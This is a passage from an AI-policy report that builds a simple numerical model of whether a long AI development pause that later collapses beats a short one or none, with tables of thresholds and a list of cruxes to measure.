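These four agreements all failed, so they can't show how often such deals collapse, and the 1963 test ban has held. They do show that good inspections may not save a deal from a change of government. A ten-year AI pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

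## When a long pause that collapses is worse than a short one: a worked comparison

Past agreements show that a pause could end with very little warning, but not whether the time gained before a collapse would make up for the rush after it. That depends on how much benefit people get from a month of pause compared with a month spent living with dangerous AI. The small model below, made for this report, illustrates the trade-off. Its inputs are assumptions, so the comparisons between pauses matter more than any single number.

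### The model

Suppose a pause begins just as AI is about to enter the danger range. Without the pause, AI would take *D* months to cross that range and reach superintelligence. The pause lasts *T* years and then collapses. Assume, as Forethought did for Plan A, that each year of the pause adds 0.7 orders of magnitude to the overhang and that each order of magnitude makes the crossing five times faster.

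Count each month inside the danger range as one month of useful preparation, because researchers can study dangerous systems and governments can react to them. A month of pause is worth *r* of such a month, so if *r* is 0.5, two months of pause do as much good as one month in the range. The total value, in months, is

*V* = 12*rT* + *D*/5^(0.7*T*)

The first term is what people gain from the pause, and the second is the time they have left for the crossing. With no pause, *V* is *D*. The table assumes that an unpaused crossing takes a year.

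| Pause | Crossing afterwards | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 |
| One year | 3.9 months | 12*r* + 3.9 |
| Three years | 0.4 months | 36*r* + 0.4 |

A one-year pause that collapses is better than no pause if *r* is above about 0.68. A three-year pause that collapses is better than no pause if *r* is above about 0.32, even though it leaves only twelve days to cross the danger range. The three-year pause is worse than the one-year pause only if *r* is below about 0.15, which would mean a month of pause is worth less than five days in the danger range.

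Both pauses collapse in that comparison. If a government instead ends the one-year pause in an orderly way and developers then take the usual twelve months, the short pause is worth 12*r* + 12. A three-year pause that collapses is worth more only if *r* is above about 0.48.

### Why the longer pause does better

The longer pause is easier to justify, even though it ends in a much bigger jump, because a collapse can't take away more than the *D* months that the crossing would have lasted. Each year of pause adds 12*r* months of value, but the first year shortens the crossing by 8.1 months, the second by 2.6 and the third by 0.9. The first year is therefore a net gain only if *r* is above 0.68, while the threshold is 0.22 for the second year and 0.07 for the third.

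The worst length for a pause is therefore somewhere in the middle. If *r* is 0.3, the total value falls from 12 to 7.4 as the pause approaches fourteen months, then rises, passing 12 again when the pause lasts about three and a quarter years. By then the crossing is so short that a longer pause can do almost no further damage to it.

The threshold keeps falling as pauses get longer. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they allow for safety work. A plan that relies on the US government allows one to three years, and a plan that needs strong international cooperation allows ten. In the model, a ten-year pause that collapses is better than no pause if *r* is above 0.1.

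The size of the speed-up also matters less than the dispute over Plan A suggests. For a three-year pause, the threshold is 0.30 if each order of magnitude makes the crossing three times faster, and 0.33 if each makes it eight times faster. The thresholds are close because nearly all of the crossing time is gone in both cases.

### What a month of pause might be worth

There are good reasons to expect *r* to be below one. The essay *Slowing AI* points out that shortly before companies deploy critical models, stronger models help with safety research, researchers know better what the dangerous systems will look like, and governments and companies are more likely to be paying attention. It concludes that time near the end is generally more valuable than earlier time, but that how much more is unclear and depends on the goal.

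So *r* may vary considerably between kinds of work. A legislature needs about as long to pass a law during a pause as at any other time, which suggests an *r* close to one. For experiments that need a dangerous model, *r* is close to zero if no such model exists yet.

Under Bostrom's assumed rates of safety progress, the first year with AGI reduces risk about eleven times as much, on a logarithmic scale, as a year without it. If a year in the danger range is as productive as that first year with AGI, *r* is about 0.09. By this rough calculation, not pausing is worth 12 months, a one-year pause that collapses is worth 5.0 months, and a three-year pause that collapses is worth 3.7 months, so the overhang objection holds in every comparison.

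But that applies to a pause before the dangerous models exist. In a later pause, *r* might start near one, so the timing of a pause could easily matter more than its length. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI companies should move.

### If the crossing would have taken five years

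A collapse can do far more damage if AI would otherwise have advanced slowly. If the crossing would have taken 60 months, a one-year pause that collapses cuts it to 19.4 months, and a three-year pause that collapses cuts it to 2.0. The one-year pause is better than no pause only if *r* is above about 3.4, and the three-year pause only if *r* is above about 1.6. The three-year pause is better than the one-year pause if *r* is above about 0.7. It is hard to believe that a month of pause is worth more than three months with the systems people are trying to make safe, so on these figures a short pause that might collapse is not worth the risk.

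These figures have a serious problem because computing power would also grow during a slow crossing. In the model, a one-year pause followed by a 19-month crossing leads to superintelligence after 31 months, more than two years earlier than if nobody had paused. That makes sense only if the pause gives developers chips they would not otherwise have had.

Suppose instead that computing power grows at the same rate with or without a pause, and that developers use it as it arrives unless a pause stops them. After a pause they then have the chips they would have had on that date anyway, so they can't reach superintelligence sooner than they would have without it. The crossing therefore can't lose more months than the pause lasted, and no threshold can be above one. With *D* and *T* both in years and *k* = 0.7 × ln 5, or about 1.13, the crossing after the pause takes

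(1/*k*) × ln[1 + (e^(*kD*) − 1) × e^(−*kT*)] years.

A 60-month crossing becomes 48 months after a one-year pause and 25 months after a three-year pause.

| Comparison | 12-month crossing, growth only in the pause | 12-month crossing, growth throughout | 60-month crossing, growth only in the pause | 60-month crossing, growth throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year beats none if *r* is above | 0.68 | 0.54 | 3.4 | 0.99 |
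| Three years beat none if *r* is above | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Three years beat one if *r* is above | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.96 |

If growth continues throughout, a three-year pause trades 35 months of slow crossing for 36 months of pause. That trade is bad if *r* is well below one, but this is much less alarming than a threshold of 1.6. The higher thresholds still matter if the pause itself supplies the chips for an intelligence explosion, as Forethought fears Plan A might. They matter less for a cap on training runs, which would probably reduce investment in chips if it had any effect.

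In Gan's model, too, computing power grows throughout, doubling every six months, and research speed rises with its square root. The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. By Gan's equations, the same progress would take about 11 months after a one-year pause and 3.6 months after a three-year pause. With these figures in the formula for *V*, a three-year pause is better than no pause if *r* is above about 0.40, and better than a one-year pause if *r* is above about 0.32.

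### Changing one assumption at a time

The variations below go back to a 12-month crossing and the original formula.

| Change to the model | One year beats none | Three years beat none | Three years beat one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Developers catch up only halfway | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| The crossing takes at least six months | 0.50 | 0.17 | Any *r* above 0 |
| Each year of pause is half as useful as the last | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
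| Every halving of the crossing does equal harm | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| New competitors cost three months per year of pause | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| The three-year pause has an even chance of ending in an orderly way | 0.68 | 0.16 | Any *r* |

Sceptics expect developers to use only part of the overhang quickly. If they recover half of the growth (in orders of magnitude), the crossing takes 6.8 months after a one-year pause and 2.2 months after a three-year pause. Both pauses then compare better with no pause, but the one-year pause gains more, so the three-year pause needs a slightly higher *r* to beat it. Slower growth in chips has the same effect.

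A minimum crossing time helps the long pause much more than the short one. If work that has to be done in sequence makes the crossing take at least six months, a three-year pause adds two years over a one-year pause without shortening the crossing.

The original formula counts the tenth year of a pause as fully as the first. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research. If each year is half as useful as the one before, even an endless pause adds only 24*r* months, and a pause that collapses can't beat having no pause unless *r* is above about 0.5. The long pause then loses most of its advantage, because its gains are limited too. Returns might also increase for a while. If leaving any one of several problems unsolved would be fatal, a short pause may achieve very little.

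The formula treats losing three weeks of a year-long crossing the same as losing three weeks when only four remain, though the second loss is much more serious. Suppose instead that danger rises more steeply, so that every halving of the crossing time does as much harm as the first, which removes six months. Each year of pause halves the crossing time about 1.6 times, so it removes nearly ten months of value however long the pause has already lasted. The threshold is then 0.81 for a pause of any length, and the total loss has no upper limit. If each halving does more harm than the one before, a longer pause is harder to justify than a shorter one.

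There is also an argument that a fast crossing is safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. A faster crossing reduces only the first danger. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) because people wait longer, but removes 0.201 because the later crossing is faster. The net effect is to lower the chance of catastrophe to about 70%, before counting anything that safety researchers learn. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because the models in use by then are already dangerous.

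Gan accepts that catch-up could add risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with speed. People who worry about overhang believe it does, but neither side has measurements.

A pause gives weaker developers time to catch up with the leaders. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match it in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If each year of pause adds enough competitors to do as much harm as losing three months of the crossing, every threshold rises by 0.25. This harm also keeps growing as the pause gets longer.

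A long pause may not collapse. If it has a probability *p* of ending in an orderly way, after which the crossing takes the full twelve months, the threshold for a three-year pause to beat no pause is 0.32 × (1 − *p*). With a 30% chance of an orderly ending, a three-year pause beats a one-year pause that is certain to collapse, even if the months of pause are worth nothing. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A implies roughly an 18% chance of collapse or serious trouble over three years. If every such case were a collapse, the threshold would be about 0.06, below even the 0.09 derived from Bostrom's rates.

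But an orderly ending probably becomes less likely as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause and watch each other for secret advances. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because computing power has kept growing. That leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating, so both countries have to pay for closer monitoring. After 18.9 months in the worked example, monitoring costs more than the deal is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, still short of three years, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

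### What else the model leaves out

In the model, the pause begins at the edge of the danger range. If AI were instead five years from the range when the pause began, a three-year pause that collapsed and led to full catch-up would leave AI where it would have been without the pause, two years short of the range. The pause would have used up political support without much changing how AI later crossed the range.

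It also treats every month in the range alike. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. If safety work is also most useful in those months, *r* is lower than an average over the whole crossing would give.

Finally, the model combines chips and algorithms into one overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, from the 2023 debate, keeps investment, chips and software separate. In its model, rapid progress begins at a fixed level of capability. Developers who reach it mainly by spending more have more software improvements left to find, and more chips to run the AI researchers who can find them. Tripling the pace of investment beforehand raises the top speed of progress from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. The essay describes these values as only illustrative, but they suggest that a pause that holds back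 software while chips accumulate could be more dangerous than its total overhang implies.

### The cruxes

Two people can agree on the size of the overhang and still disagree about whether to risk a pause. The table lists the questions likely to cause their disagreement, and measurements that could change their minds.

| Crux | Effect on the comparison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| How much is a month of pause worth? | A low *r* counts against any pause that may collapse | Whether safety methods developed only on older models work on new ones, compared with methods developed on the new models |
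| How long would the crossing take without a pause? | A slow crossing gives a collapse more to destroy | Time between capability milestones, and how much AI speeds up AI research |
| Would the pause change how many chips exist? | Extra chips could bring superintelligence forward | Chip orders and factory construction before and after a limit takes effect |
| How fast could a crossing be? | A floor of several months favours a long pause | The length of experiments and training runs that more chips cannot shorten |
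| Is a crossing of weeks far worse than one of months? | If so, the loss is no longer limited to *D* | How long companies and governments take to find a serious problem, agree on it and fix it |
| How many developers could join the race? | More competitors count against a long pause | The number of developers within a year of the frontier, and how fast they are closing the gap |
| How likely is an orderly ending? | A good chance of one favours a long pause | The cost and reliability of monitoring, and whether political support lasts |

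Researchers could start on the first of these now. Each time a company trains a new generation of models, it could record which safety methods developed on the previous generation still work and how much new work the rest need. A few generations of these records would give a first estimate of *r*, although a jump across several generations at once might be worse than estimated.
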